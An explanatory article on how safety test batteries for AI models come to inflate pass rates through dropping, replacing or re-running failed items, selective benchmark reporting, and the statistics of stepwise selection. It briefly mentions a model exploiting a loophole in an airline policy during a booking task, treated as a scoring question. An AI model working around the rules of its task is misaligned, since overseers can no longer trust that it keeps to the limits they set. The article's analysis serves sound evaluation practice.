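# Selection bias in safety test batteries built from items a model passes

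## What is a safety test battery, and how can it come to hold only items a model passes?

A safety test battery is a set of prompts or tasks that evaluators give an AI model to measure how often it behaves safely. Many batteries for language models consist of harmful requests that the model ought to refuse. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers, regulators and researchers use them to judge how far to trust the model. Selection bias enters when the people who assemble or maintain the battery let the model's results influence which items it contains, and the score then rises even though the model is no safer.

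Suppose an evaluator has 200 harmful requests and sends each one to a model once. The model refuses 160 and complies with 40. Each request, together with the rule for deciding whether a response passes or fails, is an *item*. One attempt by the model at one item is a *run*. The 200 items make up the *battery*, and the *pass rate* is 160 out of 200, or 80%. If the evaluator had started with 260 requests and discarded 60, the *candidate pool* would be the original 260. The *target population* is the wider set of situations that the 200 items represent, perhaps all the harmful requests a chatbot's users will send it over the next year.

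These terms vary between sources. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the terms tasks, trials and graders. In psychological testing, a battery is a set of whole tests that people usually take together, according to the glossary of the US National Council on Measurement in Education. AI evaluators do the equivalent when they report on several benchmarks together, each a published set of items with a common scoring method.

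The scoring rule is part of the item because a different rule can turn the same response from a pass into a failure. Often a language model acts as the "judge" that labels responses safe or unsafe, and *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of a Chinese safety benchmark, cautions that a judge's score depends on more than the tested model. Runs need a separate term because a model's response to the same item can vary. *Beyond the Singular* (2025), a statistical treatment of benchmark scores, assigns each item its own probability that the model will get it right and treats a single run's score as a noisy estimate of the average of these probabilities.

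*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, uses a set of 200 harmful prompts. It includes 140 prompts, ten from each harm category of Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other 60 come from a collection of real chatbot conversations. The researchers removed near-duplicates and prompts that only asked for offensive text to be made more polite. They based these removals on the prompts' wording, not on how the models under study answered.

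### What a reader infers from "98% passed"

Suppose a developer writes that "the model passed 98% of our safety tests". Few readers care about those particular tests. They take the sentence to mean that the model will behave safely in about 98% of similar situations, so the evidence has to support that interpretation. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, makes the general point that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test alone.

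*New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) gives the two readings separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and *generalized accuracy* is performance across the broader universe of similar questions. A figure of 98% can be correct as benchmark accuracy but far too high as generalized accuracy.

Whether a model's pass rate on a battery is a sound estimate of its pass rate on the target population depends on how the evaluator chose the items. If the evaluator draws them from that population by a rule that ignores the model's results, hard and easy items enter roughly in the proportions in which they occur. The battery's pass rate can then be too high or too low only by chance, and a larger battery reduces the error. If the model's results influence the draw, the missing items are mostly ones the model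 fails, so the pass rate is too high. Adding more items by the same method does not reduce this error. A confidence interval doesn't account for it either, because the usual formulas cover only chance variation in the draw.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme case. Two models, A and B, each solve half of all tasks of some kind. Someone builds a test from only the tasks that A solves and B fails. A scores 100% and B scores zero, entirely because of how the items were chosen.

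Ignoring the results when choosing items is necessary for the inference, but it does not by itself make a battery representative. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares two categories of harmful prompt, sexual content and violent extremism, at the same refusal rate of 0.9. The expected number of harmful responses per query in actual use differs about tenfold between them, because one kind of request is much more common. A battery needs a stated target population before anyone can say what its pass rate estimates.

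Selection bias is measured against the model's performance on *fresh items*, which are items from the target population that played no part in choosing the battery. *Inflation* is the reported pass rate minus the expected pass rate on fresh items. In the example, if the evaluator deletes 37 of the 40 failed requests, the model has refused 160 of the remaining 163, for a pass rate of 98%. If the original 200 were a fair sample, the model would refuse about 80% of fresh requests, so the inflation is about 18 percentage points.

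### How results shape a battery

The simplest way for a battery to end up with only passed items is for people to delete the failed ones. This usually starts when a failed request turns out, on closer reading, to be ambiguous, outdated or not really harmful. Some failed items should be removed. But the 160 passed requests probably include ambiguous and outdated ones too, and these stay because nobody has a reason to reread a request the model passed.

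Replacement is harder to notice because the battery stays the same size. Suppose the evaluator replaces the 40 failed requests with 40 new ones. A model that refuses 80% of such requests will refuse about 32 of them, raising its score to about 192 out of 200. Replacing the remaining eight failures raises it to about 198, or 99%, after two rounds of changes that look like routine maintenance.

Re-running failed requests keeps the items the same but selects among the runs. Suppose the model refuses 20 of the 40 failed requests about half the time. One more attempt at each turns about ten failures into passes, and the score rises from 80% to 85%. If the evaluator had also re-run the 160 passed requests, some of those would have failed. The rule for counting passes can also change scores substantially in capability testing. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites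 a finding that an agent's performance can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed consistently over eight. Evaluators sometimes have a good reason to repeat a run, such as a lost connection, but repeating only the failures biases the score.

Corrections to the scoring can have the same effect. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" as written, although it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. Anyone who reads the failures will find cases like this and want to rescore them. The opposite mistake, a pass that should have been a failure, turns up only if someone reads the passes. For example, a rule that searches for phrases of apology will pass a response that apologises and then complies. Suppose the scoring is wrong for 5% of failures and 5% of passes, so that two of the 40 failures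 are really passes and eight of the 160 passes are really failures. Correcting every error lowers the score from 80% to 77%, but a *one-sided audit*, which checks only the failures, raises it to 81%.

The last route is to select among whole benchmarks. A developer might run ten and report accurate scores for only the six on which the model did well. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues point out that developers write their own model cards, the documents that accompany a release, and can therefore show strengths and leave out failures. They add that some developers also build the benchmarks they report.

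Outsiders cannot tell these routes apart. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should publish the result for every item, because an aggregate score does not show how individual items function. But item-level results are not enough to reveal selection bias if they cover only the items that were kept, so readers need the results for the whole candidate pool.

A battery can come to hold only items a model passes even if nobody removes the ones it fails, because models improve and old benchmarks become easy. Jiang and colleagues cite RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used test of toxic output. By 2023 it could no longer tell several versions of GPT apart, and safety researchers were still using it after 2024. But keeping such a benchmark *because* the model passes it is a form of selection.

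### Why none of this needs an intent to deceive

Two research projects from 2026 chose safety items by their results, openly and for sensible reasons. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) wanted to know which parts of a language model produce refusals. They copied weights, the numerical parameters that a model learns, from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, and counted how many refusals transferred. They kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, up to 30 per condition. The test that favours model A over model B is built the same way, but here the method is appropriate because a prompt that both models already refuse could not show a transferred refusal. The safety-trained model passes on all of these prompts by design. The selection would do harm only if someone later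 quoted that result as a measure of how safe the model is.

The other case is closer to an ordinary battery. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built *JMedEthicBench* to test whether models uphold Japanese medical ethics under pressure from a persistent user. They had language models write 3,350 harmful questions, put each question to five other models, and kept the 1,935 that at least two of the five refused. The filter was meant to confirm that the questions deserved a refusal. But when nearly every model answers a question, the question may be harmless or the models may be failing, and the filter removes it in either case.

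Liu and colleagues examine this risk in an appendix. They compare 15 models from the five families that did the filtering with three models from other families, and find no significant difference in safety scores at the model level (p = 0.30). Only two of the five families score well above the outside models. As they acknowledge, the comparison has little power with only three outside models, and their interval for the difference runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points on a ten-point scale. Even with more outside models, the comparison could only detect an advantage of some models over others. If the discarded questions were ones that most models fail, the filter raised every score, including those of the three outside models. However, the final test used multi-turn conversations built around the questions instead of the questions themselves, which probably weakens the filter's effect.

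Routine item revision can also push a battery toward items the model passes. Developers of educational tests routinely screen, revise and replace items after a trial, as Jiang and colleagues describe. They use responses from a representative sample of test takers, which lets them separate a defective question from a weak candidate. An evaluator with a single model has no such sample, and can judge an item defective on the same evidence that shows the model failing it. There are still few settled rules that might prevent this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes consistent practices for valid and transparent AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge, and Wohnig and colleagues note that selective reporting often falls within current norms.

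Selecting items by their results can also lower scores. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system that picks items one at a time, partly for how well they draw out obviously harmful responses. Wohnig and colleagues object to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge, because its organisers kept only questions that five chosen models all failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against new models. A low score on such a test is no better an estimate of performance on fresh items than a high score on a battery of passed items.

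### Three other causes of the same high score

*Contamination* is the presence of test items or their answers in the model's training data, often by accident, because developers train on web text that includes benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) compares it to a student receiving the questions before an exam. The evidence comes mainly from capability tests. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answer options from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 57% of cases. A contaminated battery may still be a fair sample, so the remedy is to keep the items secret and check that the model has not been exposed to them before.

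Training on the test is a more direct way to get a perfect score. A developer takes the 40 requests that the model complied with, trains the model to refuse them, and reports 200 out of 200. Unlike item selection, this changes the model, which may now also refuse some similar requests. But the battery no longer measures how the model handles requests it wasn't trained on. To measure that, the developer has to keep a separate set of items from the people training the model, then score the model on those items afterwards.

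Choosing the best of several models can inflate the winner's score even if the items never change or leak. A developer scores ten candidate versions on the same battery and releases the one with the highest score. Even if all ten are equally safe, their scores will vary by chance, and the top score will on average overstate that version's safety. Scoring the chosen version again on items that weren't used to choose it corrects this.

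A drop in the pass rate on fresh items can reveal any of these problems, provided the items are also new to the model, but it does not show which one caused the drop. The remedies are not interchangeable. Keeping a battery secret does not stop an evaluator from deleting the items the model fails. Finalizing the items before the model's results are in addresses item selection, but it does not help if the model has already trained on those items.

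## How far does keeping the passed items inflate the pass rate?

In the example of 200 harmful requests, deleting all 40 failures raises the reported pass rate from 80% to 100%, an inflation of 20 percentage points. The pass rate on a second run of the remaining 160 requests is harder to predict, because it depends on why the model passed them the first time.

Re-running the passed requests can reveal all of the inflation or none of it. Suppose every one of the 200 requests has the same 80% chance of a refusal on any run. The 160 that passed did so by chance, and about 128 of them (80%) will pass a second run. Suppose instead that the model always refuses 160 of the requests and never refuses the other 40. All 160 will then pass every later run, although the model refuses 80% of fresh requests in both cases.

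### The formula

Let *p* be an item's chance of passing on one run, and write E[*p*] for the average of *p* over the candidate pool. An item with chance *p* stays in the battery with probability *p*, so the filter keeps a share E[*p*] of the pool. The same item stays and then also passes a second run with probability *p* × *p*, as long as the two runs are independent. Dividing the second share by the first gives the expected pass rate when the evaluator re-runs the kept items:

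re-run rate = E[*p*²] / E[*p*]

The reported rate is 100% by construction, and the expected rate on fresh items is E[*p*], provided the candidate pool was a fair sample of the target population. The re-run rate always lies between these two. Because E[*p*²] equals the square of the average plus the variance of *p*, the formula can also be written as

re-run rate = E[*p*] + Var(*p*) / E[*p*]

The re-run rate exceeds the fresh rate only to the extent that items differ in difficulty for this model. If all items have the same *p*, the variance is zero and the kept items pass at the pool's average rate when re-run. The formula does not include the number of items, so a larger battery filtered in the same way is no less inflated.

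### Two pools that both average 80%

Real pools fall somewhere between the two extremes, and to work out examples we need to describe how *p* varies from item to item. A common choice is the Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and the larger *a* + *b* is, the more tightly the items cluster around that average. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), a study of how success rates grow with repeated attempts, uses it to model the chance that a language model solves a given problem in one attempt.

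The two candidate pools below both have an average pass rate of 80%, so a single run of either would give about the same score. In the *even pool*, *p* follows Beta(8, 2), and the items are fairly alike, with about 86% having a pass probability between 60% and 95%. In the *split pool*, *p* follows Beta(0.8, 0.2). About 59% of its items pass more than 90% of the time, while 17% fail more often than they pass.

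The Beta distribution makes the effect of filtering easy to calculate. If an item's *p* comes from Beta(*a*, *b*) and the item then passes *u* of *m* runs, its updated distribution is Beta(*a* + *u*, *b* + *m* − *u*). *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) applies this rule to language models' attempts at a set of 57 problems. One pass turns Beta(8, 2) into Beta(9, 2), whose average is 9/11, or 81.8%. It turns Beta(0.8, 0.2) into Beta(1.8, 0.2), whose average is 90%. The kept items will pass at these rates when the evaluator runs them again.

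Because one pass could be a fluke, an evaluator might require three in a row before adding an item to the battery. The table gives the results for this rule and for a stricter one that requires ten passes.

| Passes required to keep an item | Even pool: share of items kept | Even pool: re-run rate | Split pool: share of items kept | Split pool: re-run rate | Fresh items, either pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
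| None | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| One | 80% | 81.8% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Three | 54.5% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 95% | 80% |
| Ten | 21.1% | 90% | 53.8% | 98.2% | 80% |

Each added pass requirement raises the re-run rate but leaves the last column unchanged, so the battery becomes more repeatable but no more representative. On the split pool, the three-pass rule removes a third of the candidate items, mostly ones that the model finds hard. Anyone who re-runs the remaining battery will get about 95% and may reasonably conclude that the reported 100% was nearly right.

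### Luck, unrepresentative content and regression to the mean

The 20 points of inflation have two parts. The model passed some of the kept items by luck, and this part disappears on a re-run. The kept items are also easier for this model than the pool they came from, and this part remains however often the evaluator re-runs them, so it can be detected only with fresh items.

With a one-pass filter, luck accounts for 18.2 points of the inflation in the even pool and content for 1.8. In the split pool, each accounts for 10. The three-pass filter leaves the total at 20 points but shifts some of it from luck to content. In the even pool, luck falls to 15.4 points and content rises to 4.6, and in the split pool, luck falls to 5 and content rises to 15.

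The fall from 100% on the first run to 81.8% or 90% on the second is regression to the mean. When someone selects cases for an extreme score that is partly luck, those cases will on average score closer to the group's mean the next time. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, gives the general rule. If both measurements are expressed in standard deviations from their means, the expected second score is the first score multiplied by *r*, the correlation between the two. In a simulation of 200 people with a correlation of 0.28, the quarter with the lowest scores on one measure averaged 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. The rule predicts an average of 0.36 below the mean on the other measure, and the simulated figure was 0.34.

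Shanks describes how psychologists who study unconscious perception often pick out the participants who scored at chance on a test of awareness, then treat them as unaware of the stimulus. Some studies select trials or items in the same way. Measurement errors cancel in the full group, but Shanks points out that this method wrongly assumes they also cancel in the chosen subgroup. The assumption fails because participants are more likely to score low enough to be selected when the error in their score is negative. A battery of passed items has the same flaw in the other direction. It keeps items the model passed by luck and drops items it failed by bad luck, which pushes the score upward.

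Shanks's rule simplifies for items that either pass or fail. Let *r* be the correlation across items between one run and the next, which is 1/11 (about 0.09) in the even pool and 0.5 in the split pool. The kept items scored 100% on the first run, 20 points above the pool average, and on the second they score *r* × 20 points above it. That gives 81.8% for the even pool and 90% for the split pool, as before. With a one-pass filter, *r* is therefore the share of the inflation that remains on a re-run, and the other 1 − *r* is luck.

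The discarded items also regress toward the mean. On a second run, the 40 failures from the even pool would pass about 73% of the time, and those from the split pool about 40%. A developer who changes the model to fix the failures and then re-runs only those items should expect these pass rates even if the change did nothing. To measure the effect of the fix, the developer would have to re-run both the changed and unchanged models on those items and compare the results.

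Re-running the kept items in the split pool lowers the score from 100% to about 90%, even though the model has not changed. Further re-runs will keep giving about 90%, while fresh items give 80%. An evaluator might therefore mistake the drop for a decline in safety, or wrongly accept 90% as the corrected figure.

### Which kind of pool do language models produce?

How much of the inflation is luck therefore depends on how consistently a model passes or fails the same item. Several studies have run each item many times, and their published figures are enough to work out how keeping only the passed items would have changed the pass rate, though none was designed to measure selection bias.

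For refusals, the most detailed evidence comes from Larsen (2025), *The Instability of Safety*, which sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each prompt was run five times at each of four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At the highest temperature, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts received more than one label over the five runs, depending on the model. The even pool would produce mixed results on about 60% of items, and the split pool on about 33%. Three of the four models refused close to 80% of the time overall, which makes the comparison fair, and all four look more consistent than the split pool. Using three labels makes mixed results more likely than pass-or-fail scoring would, so the models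 would look even more consistent if scored that way.

If so, more than half of the inflation from a one-pass filter would remain after a re-run on batteries like Larsen's. But these models have only 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger ones behave the same way. The judge's labels also vary somewhat by chance. For one of the Qwen models, the judge gave mixed labels to 5.8% of the prompts whose five responses had exactly the same text.

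In Larsen's results, requests for copyrighted material made up 112 of the 876 prompts, as sorted by keyword afterwards. The model complied with them 45.9% of the time, the highest rate of any category. This suggests that dropping every prompt the model complied with on one run would remove nearly half of these requests. The remaining battery would still have hundreds of harmful prompts and look much as it did before, but it would test copyright less thoroughly.

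Temperature also matters because a re-run at temperature zero is close to a copy of the first run. Safety benchmarks usually collect one response per prompt, often at temperature zero, according to *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026). At that setting, Larsen found more than one label on only 5% to 12% of prompts. A re-run will therefore reproduce a filtered score almost exactly, regardless of how the model would do on fresh items.

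There is similar evidence for agents, models that act through software tools. In *V3AST-Bench*, Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks that each contained a safety risk, such as a dependency that leaks credentials once installed. They ran each task four times for each of 51 combinations of a model and the software around it. Pooled over all combinations, agents caused no harm on 54.0% of tasks in a single run, 49.0% across two runs, 46.6% across three and 45.0% across four. If someone kept only the tasks that were safe on one run, about 91% (49.0/54.0) would be safe on the next. If they kept only the tasks that were safe on three runs, the figure would be about 97% (45.0/46.6), though the rate on fresh tasks would still be 54%.

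The pooling exaggerates this consistency. One combination caused harm on 97.7% of tasks over four runs and another on 18.7%, so filtering the pooled results would select for safer systems as well as easier tasks. For any single system, the re-run rate would probably exceed that system's average by less.

*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a capability test, reports how often each of 11 models passed a financial auditing task on every one of *k* runs, for *k* from one to eight. Dividing a model's two-run figure by its one-run figure gives its pass rate on a second run of the tasks it passed on the first. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both pass 44% of the time on a single run, but Sol passes both of two runs on 33% of tasks and Astra on 29%. An evaluator who kept only the tasks each model passed on the first run would therefore measure pass rates of 75% for Sol and 66% for Astra on the second, a nine-point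 gap between models with the same single-run pass rate.

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the most extreme case in the same data. It passes 28% of the time on a single run, but it passes only 20% of tasks on all of three runs and 19% on all of four. A battery of the tasks it passed three times would give a pass rate of about 95% on the next run, even though the model fails most of the tasks in the pool. The correlation *r* is roughly 0.4 for Astra and 0.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the other nine models in between.

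Other capability results look more like the even pool. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, 20 times each. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of runs, and it passed 47.5% of the tasks on all 20. So if someone kept the tasks it passed on one run, about 71% of them would be tasks it passed on all 20. The same calculation gives 31% for Kimi-K3 and 21% for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen passed 51.7% of runs but had mixed results on 78% of the tasks, so a single pass is weak evidence that Qwen can do a task reliably. Part of this variation may come from the simulated customer that each agent has to talk to, which a battery of single prompts doesn't have.

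The values of *r* in these studies differ too much for any standard correction to work. An evaluator can measure how much of a score is luck by running every item in the candidate pool at least twice. Re-running only the kept items, however many times, will not measure the inflation that isn't due to luck.

### Dropping only some of the failures

Few evaluators would delete every failure. Suppose they drop a share *d* of the failures and keep all the passes. A model with a true pass rate of 80% then reports

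0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − *d*))

At *d* = 0.5 in the running example, the evaluator drops 20 of the 40 failures and reports 160 out of 180, or 88.9%. Dropping a quarter of the failures gives 84.2%, and dropping three quarters gives 94.1%. The inflation divides between luck and content in the same proportions as before. When half the failures are dropped, the inflation is 8.9 points, and a re-run would lower the score to 80.8% in the even pool and 84.4% in the split pool.

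The effect is easier to see in odds, meaning passes per failure. An 80% pass rate is odds of 4 to 1. Dropping half the failures doubles the odds to 8 to 1, and dropping a share *d* of them multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *d*). If the evaluator also drops a share *e* of the passes, the multiplier becomes (1 − *e*)/(1 − *d*). Removing defective items therefore does not bias the score if the evaluator removes passes and failures at equal rates. An evaluator who drops 50% of the failures and 10% of the passes still reports 87.8% instead of 80%.

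A reader who knows *d* can also work backwards from the reported pass rate to the true one. A reported 98% is odds of 49 to 1 for a pass. If the developer dropped half the failures, the true rate was about 96%, and if the developer dropped nine in ten, it was about 83%.

For very safe models, the inflation is small in percentage points but can still matter. If a model fails on 1% of requests, dropping half its failures raises the pass rate from 99% to about 99.5%. This also cuts the reported failure rate by about half, so anyone who uses that rate to estimate how many harmful responses a million requests will produce will get about half the true number.

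### Choosing among whole benchmarks

The same reasoning applies when a developer runs several benchmarks and reports the best ones, although here the number of items matters. Statisticians call the effect the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes it for any procedure that picks the top few options by a noisy score and then reports those scores, including picking the top-ranked models on a leaderboard. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) studies it in online experiments at Meta and notes that the bias grows with sampling variability and with the selection threshold.

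Suppose a developer runs ten benchmarks of 100 items each, and the model's true pass rate is 80% on all of them. The observed scores will differ by chance. A score based on *n* items with true rate *π* has a standard deviation of √(*π*(1 − *π*)/*n*), which here is 4 percentage points. If we approximate the scores as draws from a normal distribution, the four highest of the ten lie on average 1.54, 1.00, 0.66 and 0.38 standard deviations above the mean. The average of these is 0.893, so the four highest scores will average about 80 + 0.893 × 4, or 83.6%.

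All 3.6 points of inflation are due to chance, and fresh items from the same four benchmarks would bring the score back to 80%. Lengthening each benchmark to 1,000 items reduces the standard deviation to about 1.3 points and the inflation to about 1.1.

But benchmarks usually differ in how hard they are for a given model. Suppose the true rates still average 80% but have a standard deviation of 10 points across benchmarks. The observed scores now vary both because the true rates differ and by chance, so their standard deviation is √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8 points. The best four scores average 0.893 × 10.8 points above the mean, which inflates the reported score by about 9.6 points, to 89.6%.

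Most of this inflation remains when the model is tested on fresh items from the same four benchmarks. The share that remains is the variance of the true rates divided by the total variance, or 100/116 (86%), which is about 8.3 of the 9.6 points. Mudd and colleagues use the same ratio in the simplest version of their estimator to set how far to pull each selected result back toward the overall mean. Longer benchmarks barely reduce the inflation in this case. With 1,000 items each, it is still about 9.0 points, nearly all of it because the four benchmarks are easier than the other six.

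Re-running the same items would remove even less of the inflation. If the items within each benchmark vary as they do in the split pool, half of the chance variation comes from the runs and half from which 100 items each benchmark contains. Re-running the four chosen benchmarks removes only the variation from the runs and leaves about 9.0 of the 9.6 points of inflation. Using fresh items from those benchmarks removes both sources of variation and leaves 8.3 points. To bring the expected inflation to zero, the developer would need new benchmarks, chosen in the same way as the original ten and without regard to the model's results.

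The inflation also grows when the developer reports fewer of its benchmarks. In the earlier example of a developer with ten benchmarks, reporting the best six inflates the pass rate by about 2.4 points when the true rates are equal and 6.4 points when they vary by 10 points. Reporting only the best one inflates it by about 6.2 and 16.6 points, respectively.

As with a filtered battery, the usual confidence interval does not account for the selection. For the 400 items in the four chosen benchmarks, the 95% interval around 89.6% is about 86.6% to 92.6%, well above the true average of 80%.

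The normal approximation is imperfect because no benchmark can score above 100%, and a true rate two standard deviations above the mean would already be at that limit. A Beta distribution with the same mean and spread gives an inflation a few tenths of a point lower than 9.6. The approximation is worse for models that almost always pass. If all ten benchmarks have 100 items and a true rate of 99%, each has about one expected failure, several will tie at a perfect score, and the inflation cannot exceed one point. The calculation also assumes that the developer ran all ten benchmarks once and then chose. If the developer instead drops one benchmark, looks at the average and tries another, the inflation depends on the steps they take.

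## How does stepwise selection work, and why do its results fail to replicate?

*Stepwise selection* means changing a set of items one at a time, basing each decision on the results so far, and stopping when no further change seems worth making. A developer does this by dropping one benchmark, checking the new average and then deciding what to drop next, and an evaluator does it by replacing failed requests one at a time. Statisticians have criticised the procedure since at least the early 1970s, mostly in regression, where researchers use it to choose variables instead of test items. The simulations below come from regression and don't involve AI models.

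A regression predicts one quantity, the *response*, from several others, the *explanatory variables*. For example, a researcher might predict blood pressure from age, weight and pulse. *R²* is the share of the variation in the response that the equation accounts for in the data used to fit it. A significance test produces a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a link at least as strong as the observed one if there were none. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

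### The rule at each step

*Forward selection* starts with no explanatory variables. The researcher tries each candidate, adds the one that improves the fit most, and repeats this until no remaining candidate would improve it significantly. *Backward selection* starts with every candidate. The researcher repeatedly removes the one that contributes least to the fit, stopping when any further removal would worsen it significantly. *Stepwise Model Fitting and Statistical Inference* (Mundry and Nunn, 2009) also describes a mixed version, in which the researcher adds variables as in forward selection but checks after each addition whether an earlier one can be removed.

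Penn State's *Model Building*, a chapter of an online statistics course, works through the mixed version with data on 13 batches of cement. The response is the heat the cement gives off as it hardens, and the four candidate predictors, *x*₁ to *x*₄, are the percentages of four compounds in the cement. A variable can enter if its p-value is below 0.15, and must leave if its p-value later rises above 0.15.

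*x*₄ enters first because it has the strongest link to the response. Its *t*-statistic (the size of an effect relative to its uncertainty) is 4.77 in absolute value, against 4.69 for *x*₂. *x*₁ enters next, followed by *x*₂. But *x*₂ and *x*₄ are closely correlated, and once both are in the equation, the p-value of *x*₄ rises to 0.205, so the procedure drops it. No other variable qualifies, and the procedure stops with *x*₁ and *x*₂.

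Forward selection never removes a variable, so its result here depends on which of two nearly tied variables enters first. When *x*₄ enters first, the procedure ends with *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₄. If *x*₂ had been slightly ahead, *x*₁ would have entered next and the procedure would have stopped with those two, because neither of the others would have qualified. A slightly different set of 13 batches could easily have put *x*₂ ahead of *x*₄.

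### Significant results from pure noise

Statisticians test how far stepwise selection misleads by applying it to random numbers, which contain no real relationships. David Freedman did this in *A Note on Screening Regression Equations* (1983). He generated 100 observations of a response and 50 explanatory variables, all independent of one another. He fitted an equation with all 50 variables, kept those that were significant at a lenient 25% level, and fitted a second equation to the same data using only those. This removes the weak variables all at once instead of one by one, but like stepwise selection, it uses the same data to choose the variables and to fit the final equation.

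Freedman repeated the exercise ten times, and Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, repeated it 1,000 times. The p-value for the whole equation averaged 0.50 with all 50 variables, as expected for noise, and 0.011 after the selection. R² fell from 0.50 to 0.31 because an equation with fewer variables cannot fit the same data as closely. But the F-statistic, which compares the variation the equation explains with the variation left over, rose from 1.05 to 3.28.

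University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Example* (2015), a teaching page, shows the same thing in a single worked example with a true stepwise search. It also uses 100 observations and 50 useless variables. The equation with all 50 has an R² of 46.2% and a p-value of 0.73, so a researcher would correctly conclude that there is no relationship. A stepwise search with a cutoff of *t* = 2 keeps two variables, which have an R² of 9.5% and pass the F-test. Lowering the cutoff to 1.645 leaves six variables, which have an R² of 22.9% and also pass.

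The F-test is misleading here because its threshold is valid only if the researcher chose those six variables before seeing the data. Six arbitrary noise variables would rarely fit this well, but six chosen from 50 because they fit well often will, and the formula doesn't account for the other 44. The first step alone involves 50 tests, and about 2.5 of them should look significant by chance at the 5% level. *Problems with stepwise regression*, Sribney's collection of statisticians' comments, includes Frank Harrell's objection that the method relies on tests designed for hypotheses specified in advance.

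Mundry and Nunn measured how quickly the error grows with the number of candidates. They simulated data sets with between two and ten noise variables, with 1,000 simulated responses for each number. When they entered all the variables together, the rate of significant equations stayed at about the expected 5%. With stepwise selection it was nearly double that for two variables and almost 40% for ten. As Mundry and Nunn point out, these figures closely follow the formula for the chance of at least one false positive in *n* separate tests:

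1 − 0.95^*n*

This gives 9.8% for two tests and 40.1% for ten. A researcher who reports the result of a stepwise search over ten useless variables is therefore about as likely to be wrong as one who runs ten separate tests and reports any that succeed.

A gentler selection rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. freerangestats.info's *Stepwise selection of variables in regression is Evil* (2024) describes 700 simulated data sets, each with 100 noise variables. The simulations selected variables using the Akaike information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra variables. On average, 5.1 of the 100 variables looked significant in the full equation and 9.5 after stepwise selection. With only 200 observations, the average after selection was above 15.

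An error in one step also makes later steps less reliable. A noise variable that enters the equation accounts for some of the random variation in the sample, so the leftover variation looks smaller than it is and the next candidate appears stronger. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992), in *The Problem of Underestimating the Residual Error Variance in Forward Stepwise Regression*, conclude that this becomes a practical concern once there is more than one variable for every four observations. (L. S. Freedman is not the Freedman of the 1983 paper.) Both of the examples with 50 variables exceed that threshold, with one variable for every two observations.

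Stepwise selection also exaggerates the effects of variables that do matter. Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, simulated a variable with a true effect of 0.05 alongside seven with no effect, using 40 observations in each data set. When stepwise selection kept the real variable, its estimated effect averaged 0.168, more than three times the true value. An effect this weak is selected mainly when chance has exaggerated it, just as an item that a model usually fails gets into a battery only on a lucky run. In a separate simulation with 20 noise variables, the 95% confidence intervals for the selected variables contained the true value only 41.9% of the time.

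Lukacs and colleagues used stepwise selection as an example, and stress that most methods that choose a single best equation from a small sample would produce similar results. The underlying fault is *overfitting*, which Babyak's *What you see may not be what you get* (2004) defines as capitalising on the idiosyncrasies of the sample at hand. A new sample has different idiosyncrasies, so variables selected because of the old ones no longer predict the outcome. Ronan Conroy, another contributor to Sribney's collection, summarises a textbook's warning that stepwise models often fail on new data and that researchers rarely test them this way.

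### What the final equation leaves out

A larger sample helps less than one might hope. In 1992, Derksen and Keselman reported a simulation study that mixed real variables with noise variables. Sample size made little practical difference to how many of the real variables the procedure found. The number of noise variables it selected depended on how many candidate variables there were.

They also found a way to estimate the true R². The usual adjustment for an equation with *k* variables and *n* observations is

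adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (*n* − 1) / (*n* − *k* − 1)

Researchers normally set *k* to the number of variables in the final equation. Derksen and Keselman got accurate estimates by setting it to the total number of candidates instead. In the Wisconsin example, setting *k* to 6 lowers R² only from 22.9% to 17.9%. Setting it to 50 gives a result well below zero, so the equation provides no evidence of any relationship. A reader who sees only the final equation cannot make this correction without knowing how many variables the researcher tried.

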